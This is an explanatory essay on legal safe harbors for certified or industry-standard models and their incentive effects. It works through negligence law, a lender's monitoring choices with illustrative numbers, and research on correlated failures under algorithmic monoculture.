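# Liability Safe Harbors for Validated or Industry-Standard Models and Their Incentive Effects

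## What a liability safe harbor for models is

A liability safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a party from some or all liability if it meets conditions stated in advance. When the rule concerns a predictive or decision-making model, the conditions often require that an authorized body has certified the model, an outside tester has validated it, or most of the industry already relies on it. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have adopted or proposed such rules for mortgage lending, housing, medical devices, self-driving cars and, more recently, advanced AI.

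Suppose a mortgage lender buys a credit-scoring model that hundreds of other lenders also use. The company that built the model is its developer, and the lender, which uses it to make decisions, is its deployer. The model confuses an applicant's records with those of a stranger who has defaulted on several loans, and gives her a low score. The lender turns her down, and she loses the house she had agreed to buy. When she complains, the lender answers that everyone uses this model. A safe harbor can turn that answer into a legal defense. Without one, the answer helps the lender but is seldom enough to protect it from liability.

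### The default rule

Most claims for accidental harm in the United States rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of judge-made law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Its general definition of negligence, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, depends mainly on how likely the conduct was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. Lawyers shorten this to B < PL, meaning that reasonable care requires a precaution when its burden (B) is smaller than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L). The injured person must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused her harm as a result. The standard of proof is "more likely true than not true", in the wording of *General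 Negligence*, a model jury instruction from Massachusetts.

Under strict liability, even a careful defendant must pay for the harm they cause. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the standard examples of keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. According to the paper, courts rarely extend the list. Most courts also do not, so far, treat software as a "product" unless it is part of a physical one, which limits how far the stricter parts of product liability law apply to it. The argument about models is therefore mostly about negligence.

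The applicant's claim is also harder because her loss is purely financial, and the general duty of care mainly protects people's bodies and property. Ramakrishnan has proposed elsewhere that courts widen the duty to cover economic and emotional injury when a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others adapt) behaves much like a human wrongdoer. For now, a rejected applicant may do better to sue under a statute, such as one against discrimination in lending. A safe harbor can also apply to that kind of claim.

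The classic case on how far common practice excuses a defendant involves two tugboats. In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, a place of shelter, around midnight on the 8th in fair weather, met a gale the next day, and lost one barge each off New Jersey. Four other tows had stopped at the breakwater, partly because of that morning's radio forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The masters of the two tugs heard neither forecast because their radios, which were their own and kept partly for amusement, did not work. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios.

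In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, held the tugs liable for lacking radios even though the trade had not generally adopted them. Common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", and courts must in the end decide what care requires. This famous passage went further than the case needed. Hand also found no custom, since some tugs had radios and others did not, and concluded that those who had them were right. This narrower ground may matter more to the lender. If even a few competitors check a low score against the applicant's own file before refusing a loan, their practice becomes evidence against lenders that don't.

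Medicine is the main exception, because courts measure a doctor against the customary practice of the profession. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) point out in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that this deference mostly goes to professions that license and discipline their own members. Computer science, the field that produces AI, does not do this.

Complying with a regulation protects a defendant about as much as following custom does. Under the Restatement of 1965, a defendant who complied with a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. Under the 1998 Restatement on products, courts likewise consider compliance when deciding whether a product is defective, but they can still find a defect.

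Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, explains why treating compliance as a minimum need not show disrespect for regulators. A regulation may address only one of two risks that the duty of care covers. A defendant who complies has then met a minimum, and the court must still consider the other risk. For example, if a regulator requires credit-scoring models to predict default accurately across all borrowers, a lender whose model passes has shown little about whether the model mixes up people's records. Geistfeld says compliance can be a complete defense when the regulators weighed the whole range of risks and decided how much care is right, and nothing unusual about the case calls for more.

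The pattern seems to hold for newer technology. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed what they describe as a fairly small set of reported decisions and found that compliance with a standard was almost never conclusive. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case over a fatal crash, the judge allowed Tesla to rely on an industry classification under which the driver must supervise the car at all times. The jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to carry less weight than most, because custom is persuasive when it reflects long experience, and there has been little time to gain that experience with AI.

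*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already have legal force through negligence law. Legal force here means that a jury may weigh the standards as evidence. Because there is no single federal standard of care for AI, Corporate Compliance Insights expects courts to assemble one from industry practice, internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony. A safe harbor reduces the uncertainty for developers and deployers, who cannot know in advance what standard a court will assemble.

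### How strong the protection can be

Lawmakers can give a model's certificate or popularity more weight in several ways. The table ranks them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of protection | Effect on the lawsuit | What the injured person must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | The jury may count the model's standing in the defendant's favor | The ordinary case: duty, lack of care, causation and harm |
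| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes reasonable care at the outset | The ordinary case, with evidence strong enough to overturn the assumption |
| Affirmative defense | The defendant wins by proving that it met the conditions, even if it was careless | The ordinary case; she then loses unless the defendant's proof fails |
| Preemption | Federal law displaces the state claim | A claim that lies outside the displaced area, and then the ordinary case |
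| Full immunity | No claim of the covered kind can succeed | That the immunity does not reach this defendant or this conduct, and then the ordinary case |

A presumption of reasonable care may be weaker than it sounds, because the injured person in a negligence suit already has to prove carelessness. The presumption matters mainly if the court demands unusually strong evidence to overturn it. An affirmative defense protects the defendant more, although the defendant has to prove it. Once the lender proves that its model held a valid certificate, the applicant can lose even with overwhelming evidence of carelessness.

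Preemption is stronger still where it applies, but Hurwitz and Lu stress that courts look for a clear sign that Congress meant to displace state claims, and detailed federal rules alone are not enough. Scope can also change the ranking. An immunity that covers only one type of user may leave an injured person better off than a defense open to everyone in the chain, because she can still sue someone else.

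### What earns the protection

Five kinds of condition can earn protection, alone or in combination, and they differ a good deal in what they reveal about the model.

Certification is a formal finding by an authorized body that a model or its developer meets a published standard, so it can be no better than the standard and the body's checks. Outside validation bears more directly on performance, since someone independent has tested the model and found that it predicts as claimed. But the finding holds only for a stated use, and a credit score that worked on salaried borrowers may do badly on the self-employed. Industry-standard status requires no test, only that many organizations use the model or that a recognized body has set it as a standard. A legislature that accepts this condition in effect reverses *The T.J. Hooper* for the models it covers.

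The other two conditions concern conduct. A rule can require the deployer to use the model as its developer intended, which would deny protection to a lender that used a score built for credit cards on mortgages. Or it can require an organization to follow a risk-management process, which involves listing the risks, testing for them, keeping records and putting someone in charge. An organization can follow such a process faithfully and still deploy a bad model.

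Texas has enacted a process-based defense. Chapter 552 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully, along with several other uses. Unequal effects on a protected group do not by themselves prove that intent. Only the state attorney general can sue, and only after giving 60 days' notice. A company can avoid the suit by fixing the violation and documenting the fix within that period. Penalties for a violation that cannot be fixed range from $80,000 to $200,000.

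The chapter gives every defendant a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. It also bars liability if the defendant discovers a violation through feedback from others, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. The NIST framework matters only for the internal review, which counts if the defendant substantially complies with the framework's version for generative AI or with another recognized framework. Adopting the framework is therefore not enough for this defense, because the defendant must also have discovered the violation. This rewards companies for looking for violations, though perhaps only weakly, since a company that merely reads its complaints could qualify through feedback without adopting a framework or running tests.

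The defense applies to the state's action for penalties, so it would not defeat the rejected applicant's suit for damages under another law. The chapter itself gives her no right to sue. A federally insured lender that complies with all banking laws automatically counts as complying with the ban on discrimination.

Under Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to officially recognized standards is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, so far as the standards cover them. This presumption resembles a liability safe harbor, but a person seeking compensation relies instead on the revised Product Liability Directive or tort law. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) emphasizes that liability under these laws is a separate question from regulatory compliance.

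### Why lawmakers offer it, and what could go wrong

The argument for stronger protection predates AI. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute argued that regulators have expertise and can consider a risk as a whole, while a jury sees only the case before it. According to Geistfeld, the study concluded that adding liability to regulation could deter valuable activities, and that courts should accept regulatory compliance as a defense more often.

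The first argument for a safe harbor for models is predictability. A lender that knows which models qualify does not have to guess how juries in different states will judge its choice. Lawsuits also cost less if they can end once the lender produces a certificate, without rival experts disputing how the model works.

Protection may also speed up the adoption of better tools. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, cites a trade association's comment that insurers have had AI that can analyze images of car crashes for years, but have been afraid to use it because of the liability. This is one interested party's account, but the incentive is plausible because a company that keeps its old method, even a worse one, can cite industry custom in its defense.

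The remaining argument is that offering protection can get developers to accept scrutiny. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes immunity as a "carrot" that governments can exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Without this exchange, a developer has some reason to avoid audits, since a bad finding could later become evidence against it.

Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a legislature may make this trade but advise caution. Rules can fall behind a fast-moving technology, while a court can judge the precautions available at the time of the harm. Companies may find one agency easier to influence than many courts. The threat of damages also gives a developer a reason to do more than the rules require, and full protection for compliance would remove that reason. One commenter warned NTIA of "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits to escape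 liability. Under a shield, the applicant who lost the house bears the loss herself unless another defendant remains or the law provides something like the no-fault compensation fund that Haykel calls a "net".

Protection from liability can also change deployers' behavior. The worries are concentration, correlated failure and reduced vigilance, meaning that deployers put less effort into testing, monitoring and overriding a model. That effort costs money, and the prospect of paying damages is one reason to spend it. A lender with a complete defense has less reason to investigate why a score looks odd.

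If only some models qualify, lenders have a reason to choose a protected model even when another would suit their borrowers better, so use becomes concentrated in the protected models. If protection depends on industry-standard status, this incentive grows with adoption, because each new user makes the model more standard. Concentration also removes the sort of evidence that decided *The T.J. Hooper*, where a few tugs carried radios, which showed that the others could have carried them too.

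Correlated failures are errors that occur together across organizations because the errors share a cause. They become more likely under algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar models. An applicant who is refused because one lender's model mixed up her records can ordinarily try another lender. If all the lenders use that model, each is likely to refuse her.

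## How a shield changes a deployer's care and choice of model

A deployer decides which model to buy and how closely to monitor it afterwards. A shield can distort either decision, and correcting one distortion may do little to correct the other. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose the mortgage lender must choose between model S, the industry-standard credit-scoring model, and model A, a less common one that costs $3,000 a year more. In a failure, the model mixes up the records of many applicants, which costs them $1,000,000 in total. Without monitoring, S has a 4% chance of failing each year. Spending $10,000 a year to check a sample of low scores against the applicants' own files lowers that chance to 1%. The same monitoring lowers A's chance from 3% to 0.5%. The lender wants only to minimize its average yearly cost, and it pays for all the harm unless a shield protects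 it.

With these numbers, S without monitoring costs $40,000 a year, all of it expected harm (4% of $1,000,000). S with monitoring costs $20,000, made up of $10,000 for the checks and $10,000 in expected harm. A with monitoring costs $18,000, made up of $3,000 for the better model, $10,000 for the checks and $5,000 in expected harm. The table gives the lender's yearly cost for each choice under full liability and under three shields that cover only S. It leaves out the basic price of S, which the lender pays in every case. In the table, q is the chance that injured applicants overcome a presumption in the lender's favor.

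| Lender's choice | Full liability | Full immunity for S | Immunity for S if monitored | Presumption for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, unmonitored | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 × q |
| S, monitored | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 + $10,000 × q |
| A, unmonitored | $33,000 | $33,000 | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| A, monitored | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |

The full-liability column also shows the total cost to everyone, since others bear the harm when the lender doesn't pay for it. Under full liability, the lender's cheapest choice, A with monitoring, is therefore also the best one overall.

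### Three shields for the standard model

Under full immunity, using S without monitoring costs the lender nothing. The applicants bear $40,000 a year in expected harm, and the total cost is $22,000 higher than it needs to be. The lender would choose S even over a version of A that never failed, because A would still cost it $3,000 more.

Besides lawsuits, the risk of losing customers after a failure may restrain a lender. But under full immunity, the lender would have to lose more than about $333,000 of its own money in each failure before monitoring S paid for itself, and more than $1.6 million before it switched to A. A press scandal might cost a large bank that much, but applicants who never learn why they were refused probably won't.

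Immunity that depends on monitoring does much better. Monitored S now costs the lender $10,000 and monitored A costs it $18,000, so the lender buys S and monitors it, even though A is the better model. The total cost is $20,000, only $2,000 above the best available. Even if monitoring eliminated A's failures, A would still cost the lender $13,000. To win this customer without a shield of its own, A's developer would have to undercut S by more than $5,000 or build a model that failed less than 0.7% of the time without monitoring. The yearly loss of $2,000 could grow if developers stop improving models that nobody has a reason to buy.

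A rebuttable presumption lies between these cases. The lender pays for a failure of S only if the applicants overcome the presumption, which happens with probability q. Unmonitored S therefore costs the lender $40,000 × q on average, and monitored S costs $10,000 + $10,000 × q, so monitoring S is cheaper when q exceeds 1/3. Monitored A costs $18,000 regardless of q, which is less than monitored S when q exceeds 0.8.

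The thresholds are far apart because monitoring S has a much larger net benefit than switching to A. Monitoring S costs $10,000 and prevents $30,000 of expected harm, so it remains worthwhile even if the lender pays for less than half of the harm. A is better than S by only $2,000 overall, and the lender would have to pay for all of A's failures. If applicants overcame the presumption 70% of the time, the lender would monitor properly but still buy S, the worse model, and a regulator who inspected only its monitoring would find nothing wrong.

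Using a single value of q is a simplification, since a lender that never monitored should be easier to beat in court. Suppose applicants succeed 60% of the time against a lender that did not monitor and 10% of the time against one that did. S then costs the lender $24,000 without monitoring and $11,000 with it. The lender has a strong reason to monitor and even less reason than before to consider A. Such a presumption has nearly the same effect as immunity conditional on monitoring.

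### What changes under a negligence rule

Most lenders face a negligence rule, which is less strict than the full-liability baseline. Monitoring S costs $10,000 and prevents $30,000 of expected harm, so a lender that doesn't monitor S is negligent under the B < PL test. A lender that does monitor it owes nothing if the court considers only monitoring. Monitored S then costs the lender $10,000, compared with $13,000 for monitored A, so even without a shield the lender buys S, as it would under conditional immunity.

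The court may go further and treat the choice of model as part of reasonable care. Replacing monitored S with monitored A costs $3,000 and lowers expected harm by $5,000, so the lender was careless to buy S. If the lender must pay for S's failures, S costs it $20,000 and A costs $13,000, so it would choose A. If the court made it pay only for the half of S's failures that A would have avoided, S would cost $15,000 and the lender would still choose A.

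How much a shield for industry-standard models worsens the choice of model therefore depends on whether courts would otherwise compare models. Applicants suing the lender would need evidence about a model the lender never ran, including how it would have performed on the lender's own borrowers, as the equivalent of the working radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. That evidence may be hard to get. Where it is, much of the distortion toward S already exists under ordinary negligence law. The main new danger in a shield is then the loss of monitoring, so a shield that requires monitoring would change little.

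Negligence also leaves some harm with the applicants. If the lender buys A and monitors it, they bear the remaining $5,000 themselves.

### When the developer can be liable too

Suppose now that the law makes the developers, rather than the lender, pay for the harm, and that they add the expected damages to their prices. If a developer can see whether the lender monitors, it can offer a discount for monitoring, and the lender again chooses A and monitors it, for $18,000. If the developer can't see this, the lender has no reason to monitor. Expecting this, the developers charge for the risk of an unmonitored model, so S costs $40,000 and A costs $33,000. The lender buys A, the better model, but doesn't monitor it. This is roughly the reverse of the result under conditional immunity, where the lender monitored but didn't choose the better model.

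*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyzes this trade-off in more detail. In its model, an expert such as a physician or a lawyer asks an AI system whether a risky step, such as surgery or a trial, is likely to turn out well. Sometimes the system hallucinates, giving a plausible but baseless answer that is no more reliable than a coin toss. The expert can pay for a check that catches a fixed share of hallucinations. The developer can invest in accuracy, but the expert cannot observe how much it invests.

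If the expert is liable, they check when checking is worthwhile and take the risky step only when the evidence justifies it. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, since buyers will not pay extra for accuracy they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but the expert usually checks too little. An expert who worries about their reputation may instead avoid the system altogether, because they foresee that they won't bother to check it and will look bad if it fails.

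Checking by the expert also weakens the developer's incentive to improve accuracy. A liable developer benefits from accuracy only when it prevents hallucinations the expert would have missed. If checks catch 80% of hallucinations, as in one of the paper's illustrations, each small gain in accuracy saves the developer 80% less than it would without checks. So when experts get better at checking, the developer can end up supplying a less accurate system.

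De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable can be the better rule only if it leads to worthwhile checking, as it does when the technology is moderately accurate. Once the technology is good enough that checking adds little, it is better to hold the developer liable. A statute that fixes who is protected may therefore suit one generation of models but not the next. If neither party is liable, the expert checks poorly and the developer does not invest.

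They also consider a rule under which the expert is liable unless they checked, in which case the developer pays. This resembles the lender's conditional immunity, except that injured people still have someone to sue. The rule leads to more checking than is worthwhile, and some checks don't affect what the expert does. If a court can verify that the expert checked but not what they found, an expert with little reputation at stake may check, discover a hallucination and go ahead anyway. A lender could similarly commission an audit for the legal protection and ignore the results. Requiring the lender to act on the audit's findings would be more useful than requiring only the audit, but harder to enforce.

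One result supports validation without a shield. If buyers can observe a system's accuracy, making the expert liable produces the best outcome on both sides, because the developer can charge for improvements. Published test results might give buyers some of that information.

Mandatory standards can shift effort between companies in a similar way. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety standard that applies only to downstream companies can leave products less safe than no standard at all. In the simplest version of the paper's game, a developer builds a general-purpose model with some level of safety, and a specialist company adapts it and can make it safer. The two share revenue, which rises in proportion to the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

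Suppose they split the revenue equally, so each earns half a unit of revenue for every unit of safety in the product. A company that adds x units of safety gains x/2 and pays x², so its best choice is x = 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the developer can now choose to add no safety itself, because the specialist must then supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market. The specialist stays because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product becomes slightly less safe. Without the rule, this tactic would have failed because the specialist would have added only 0.25.

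The drop from 0.5 to 0.49 is tiny, but a lower bar can cause a larger one. If the developer adds nothing, it earns half of whatever level the regulator sets, which exceeds its original profit for any bar above 0.375. With an equal split, then, any bar between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and bars near 0.375 reduce its safety by about a quarter. The paper proves that some bar reduces safety under any division of revenue that leaves both companies a share.

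In a later version of the paper, which adds investment in performance, Laufer and colleagues prove a similar result for cases in which both companies would have invested in safety and performance without regulation. A minimum safety standard for the developer alone does not backfire, and suitable standards for both companies can help everyone. In the simple game, requiring a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product doubles the level of safety and raises each company's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each company would have committed to do more if it could have trusted the other to do the same, and the regulation makes both commitments binding.

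Yildirim (2026) reported the paper's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, which is broader than the result. Laufer is more careful in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* He compares the problem to a rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. He adds that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

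Applying the result to safe harbors is an extrapolation. If protection is valuable enough that every deployer wants it, a weak condition for earning it could work like a weak rule, and developers could leave the work of meeting it to deployers. The game also assumes that safer products bring in more revenue, which may not hold for credit scores, because lenders pay for the model while applicants suffer most of its errors. Without the extra revenue, neither company would invest much, so there would be less safety for a weak rule to undermine.

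### Why liability alone may fail

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better than the other, and that using both is generally better than using one. The threat of damages may be too weak because injured people may not sue and the party responsible may be unable to pay. Regulators, however, know too little about the risks that particular parties pose. Shavell's companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), adds administrative costs to the considerations that should decide between the two.

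The lender's case shows how much the first two problems can matter. Suppose the lender expects to pay for only a fraction x of the harm, whichever model it uses. Monitored A then costs it $13,000 + $5,000 × x and monitored S costs $10,000 + $10,000 × x, so it chooses monitored A only if x is above 0.6. Between 0.35 and 0.6 it chooses monitored S. Below 0.35 it stops monitoring, because unmonitored A, at $3,000 + $30,000 × x, is cheaper than monitored S. At still lower values it also avoids the extra $3,000 for A by using unmonitored S.

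Insolvency has this effect without any change in the law. A lender with $500,000 in assets can pay for at most half of a $1,000,000 failure, so it behaves as if x were 0.5 and buys S. A lender with $300,000 does not monitor. A small developer whose model many companies use has the same problem, particularly if the model fails for all of them at once. Making such a developer liable adds little to its incentives if it would go bankrupt either way.

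Regulation can help here because it applies before anyone has been hurt. A rule requiring lenders to monitor would bind a lender with $300,000 as much as a rich one. But it would not lead that lender to buy A, and a regulator could require A only if it knew that A was better for this lender's borrowers. A solvent lender that expects to pay damages has a reason to find out whether A is better. In Shavell's model, the best regulatory standard is therefore lower when combined with liability than when used alone. The standard sets a minimum for those whom lawsuits do not deter, and liability leads those who pose unusual risks to do more.

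This further supports Van der Merwe and colleagues' caution about complete shields. If lawmakers keep the standard at the low level that suited joint use, riskier deployers have no reason to exceed it. A shield can still be justified when regulators know the risks well and lawsuits are expensive. This is close to Geistfeld's condition that regulators have weighed the whole range of risks. A shield is harder to justify for a new kind of model. Insolvency is also a poor argument for immunity, since a deployer that cannot pay damages already has too little reason to be careful.

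### Evidence from pilots and physicians

The theory predicts that shielding one party from liability will change how much care the other takes, and that people will move toward whatever practice the law protects. There is little direct evidence on predictive models, but two changes in American law test these predictions in other fields.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most product liability claims against the makers of small planes once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) uses this cutoff to study the people who own and fly these planes. Turning 18 made no legal difference to a plane before the Act, so the paper compares how accident rates changed on either side of the cutoff once the Act passed. This helps separate the effect of the law from the effects of age and of general trends in flying.

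They found that ending the makers' liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 14%. Accidents that did not involve mechanical failure, which pilots can do more to prevent, fell notably. Owners retired some old planes, and pilots flew less at night and filed more flight plans. The likely explanation is that pilots and their families could no longer count on compensation from the maker, so they had more to lose from a crash.

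This supports the idea that protecting a developer can make a deployer more careful, but only if the deployer is left with the loss. A pilot can be hurt in a crash, whereas a lender does not bear the harm to an applicant it wrongly refuses. The lender would therefore become more careful only if applicants could still sue it or if it suffered in some other way. If the lender had the shield, the same logic would predict less care. The study does not test that case, but its finding that care depends on who bears the loss makes the prediction more believable.

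It also provides little evidence on how a shield affects developers. The planes that lost coverage were at least 18 years old, and their makers could not redesign them. A developer can keep changing a model while customers are using it, so protection could affect its effort much sooner. Some of the improvement in safety also came from less flying. The equivalent for a lender would be to rely on its model less often, which may or may not be good for applicants.

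The second test concerns how a legal standard influences medical practice. Many American states long judged physicians by the medical custom of each physician's locality, but over several decades a number of these states switched to a national standard. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) used hospital discharge records to compare states before and after this change, with other states as a control. It measured how far each state's use of certain treatments and diagnostic procedures, such as cesarean delivery, was from the national average.

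After a state adopted the national standard, the gap between its procedure rates and the national rates shrank by 30 to 50%. Physicians seem to have moved toward the practice that would protect them in court, whether that meant doing a procedure more often or less often. Frakes found no evidence that patients' health changed as a result.

This is probably the better evidence for the worry that a shield will lead deployers to converge on a few models. Physicians have strong professional views and treat patients one at a time, yet their practice still converged when the legal benchmark moved. A lender choosing software may have fewer reasons to resist. But at least half of the original gap remained, so the law was only one influence among several. A national standard also exposes physicians who depart from it to liability, while a safe harbor may only reward deployers who conform. If ordinary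 negligence law still applies to A unchanged, the incentive to choose S could be weaker than the one Frakes measured.

The finding on health suggests that practice can become more uniform without making the average patient worse off. But physicians following a national custom still examined their own patients and could depart from the custom when a case looked unusual. The study did not measure whether they became less watchful, and a comparison of average outcomes would reveal little about rare errors that affect everyone who follows the same practice.

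## What happens when many organizations use the same model

"Correlated failure" can refer to three harms. Many organizations may suffer losses at the same time, all of them may refuse the same person, or they may make worse choices as a group even when nothing malfunctions. A liability shield that draws lenders toward model S could contribute to any of these, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

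### Losses that arrive together

Suppose 100 lenders each have a 1% chance of a serious model failure in any year. The average is one failure a year, whether the lenders use 100 unrelated models or share one. If the failures are independent, the number of failures per year has a variance of 0.99, and the chance that ten or more lenders fail in the same year is about 8 in 100 million. If the lenders share a model that fails for all of them or for none, the variance is 99 and the chance of ten or more failures is 1%.

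The shared model would also look safer most of the time. It would have no failures in 99 years out of 100, compared with about 37 out of 100 for the unrelated models. A regulator who judged the shared model on its first ten years would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

Suppose each failure does $1 million of harm, and a developer with $20 million in assets must pay for it. If failures came one or two at a time, the developer could almost always pay in full. When a shared model fails at all 100 lenders at once, the harm is $100 million and the developer can pay only a fifth of it. Sharing a model worsens the insolvency problem, even though the average harm is the same.

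Real models fall between these extremes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for them. If each of N deployers makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². Adding deployers shrinks only the first term. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 lenders spread their risk about as well as nine independent ones, and adding more lenders could never spread it better than ten independent ones would.

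To estimate ρ, they gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining behavior was so correlated across models that pooling any number of them would remove only about half of the variance. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. The developer result is weak evidence because seven models give only 21 pairs.

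In a simulated market, the same researchers found that adding language-model traders moved prices closer to true value. But when every trader received commentary wrongly claiming that the asset was overvalued, pricing errors reached five to seven times their baseline level. Whether the traders' similar behavior helped or harmed pricing depended on the quality of the information they shared.

### When everyone refuses the same person

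If five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants and their errors are independent, all five will refuse about 3 in 10,000 good applicants. If they share a model, all five will refuse the same 20%, or 2,000 in 10,000. Good applicants who try all five get one wrongful refusal on average in either case, but a shared model concentrates the refusals on fewer people.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this concentration by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if errors were independent. Independent lenders score 1, and the five lenders with a shared model score 625.

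The best field evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and the vendor's models used the results to recommend for or against them. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. The average rejection rate was about 42%, so a rough calculation would predict 0.02% if the decisions were independent. The observed rate is also clearly above the paper's more careful baseline, which allows for differences between positions.

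Applying more widely might have helped these applicants. When the researchers ran 939 of the vendor's applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people apply to a limited range of jobs. In a simulation restricted to jobs that similar applicants had sought, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

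For comparison, they reanalyzed an experiment that had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Total rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted calls from employers rather than a model's recommendations.

Few of the vendor's applicants faced exactly the same model at two employers. Most of the similarity came from different models that used the same stored game results. Similarly, two lenders with different models may well both refuse an applicant if they buy the same faulty credit file.

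### Worse choices without a breakdown

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared model can do harm even when it works as intended. In their setup, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm can use its own reviewer or a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every buyer.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Only one of three candidates is strong. Each firm's own reviewer ranks the strong candidate first 50% of the time and otherwise ranks all three at random, so a firm choosing first hires her with probability 2/3. The vendor's model ranks her first 70% of the time and otherwise ranks all three at random, raising that probability to 80% and making the model clearly better for a firm on its own.

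If both firms use the model, the second firm to choose gets no new information and takes the next name on the same list. Both miss the strong candidate whenever the model ranks her last, which happens 10% of the time. If both use their own reviewers, the first firm passes her over with probability 1/3. The second firm then evaluates the two remaining candidates independently and passes her over with probability 1/4, so both firms miss her only 8.3% of the time.

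The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate, averaged over choosing first and second.

| | Rival uses its own reviewer | Rival uses the vendor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewer | 46% | 41% |
| Firm uses the vendor's model | 54% | 45% |

A firm gains by buying the model whatever its rival does. So both buy it, and each ends up with a 45% chance instead of 46%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver. In this example, both firms buy the model and end up worse off only if it puts the strong candidate first between 60% and 75% of the time, not counting the times it does so by luck. Below 60%, at least one firm does better by keeping its own reviewer. Above 75%, the model is good enough that sharing it helps both.

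Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the firms' own reviewers are, there is a more accurate shared model that has this effect, provided two conditions hold. One is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's top candidate is better on average than its second. The other is that the firm choosing second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

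Several standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but in another, the Plackett-Luce model, sharing makes no difference. The losses in the paper's realistic examples are small. Total quality falls by about 4% in one case with two firms, and each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551 in a case with three. Much worse cases can be constructed, but the result is stronger evidence that the harm can occur than that it is large.

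### Whether different models fail differently

Language models, at least, often make the same errors, which limits how much of this lawmakers could prevent by protecting several models instead of one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

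Some shared errors are unsurprising, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and people might choose it too. It is more worrying that accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Models from the same company were only modestly more alike.

They also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, since every firm would interview the same quarter. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than using a single model would, but far more than independent rankings would. Some of those applicants may have been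 poor fits whom any sensible firm would reject.

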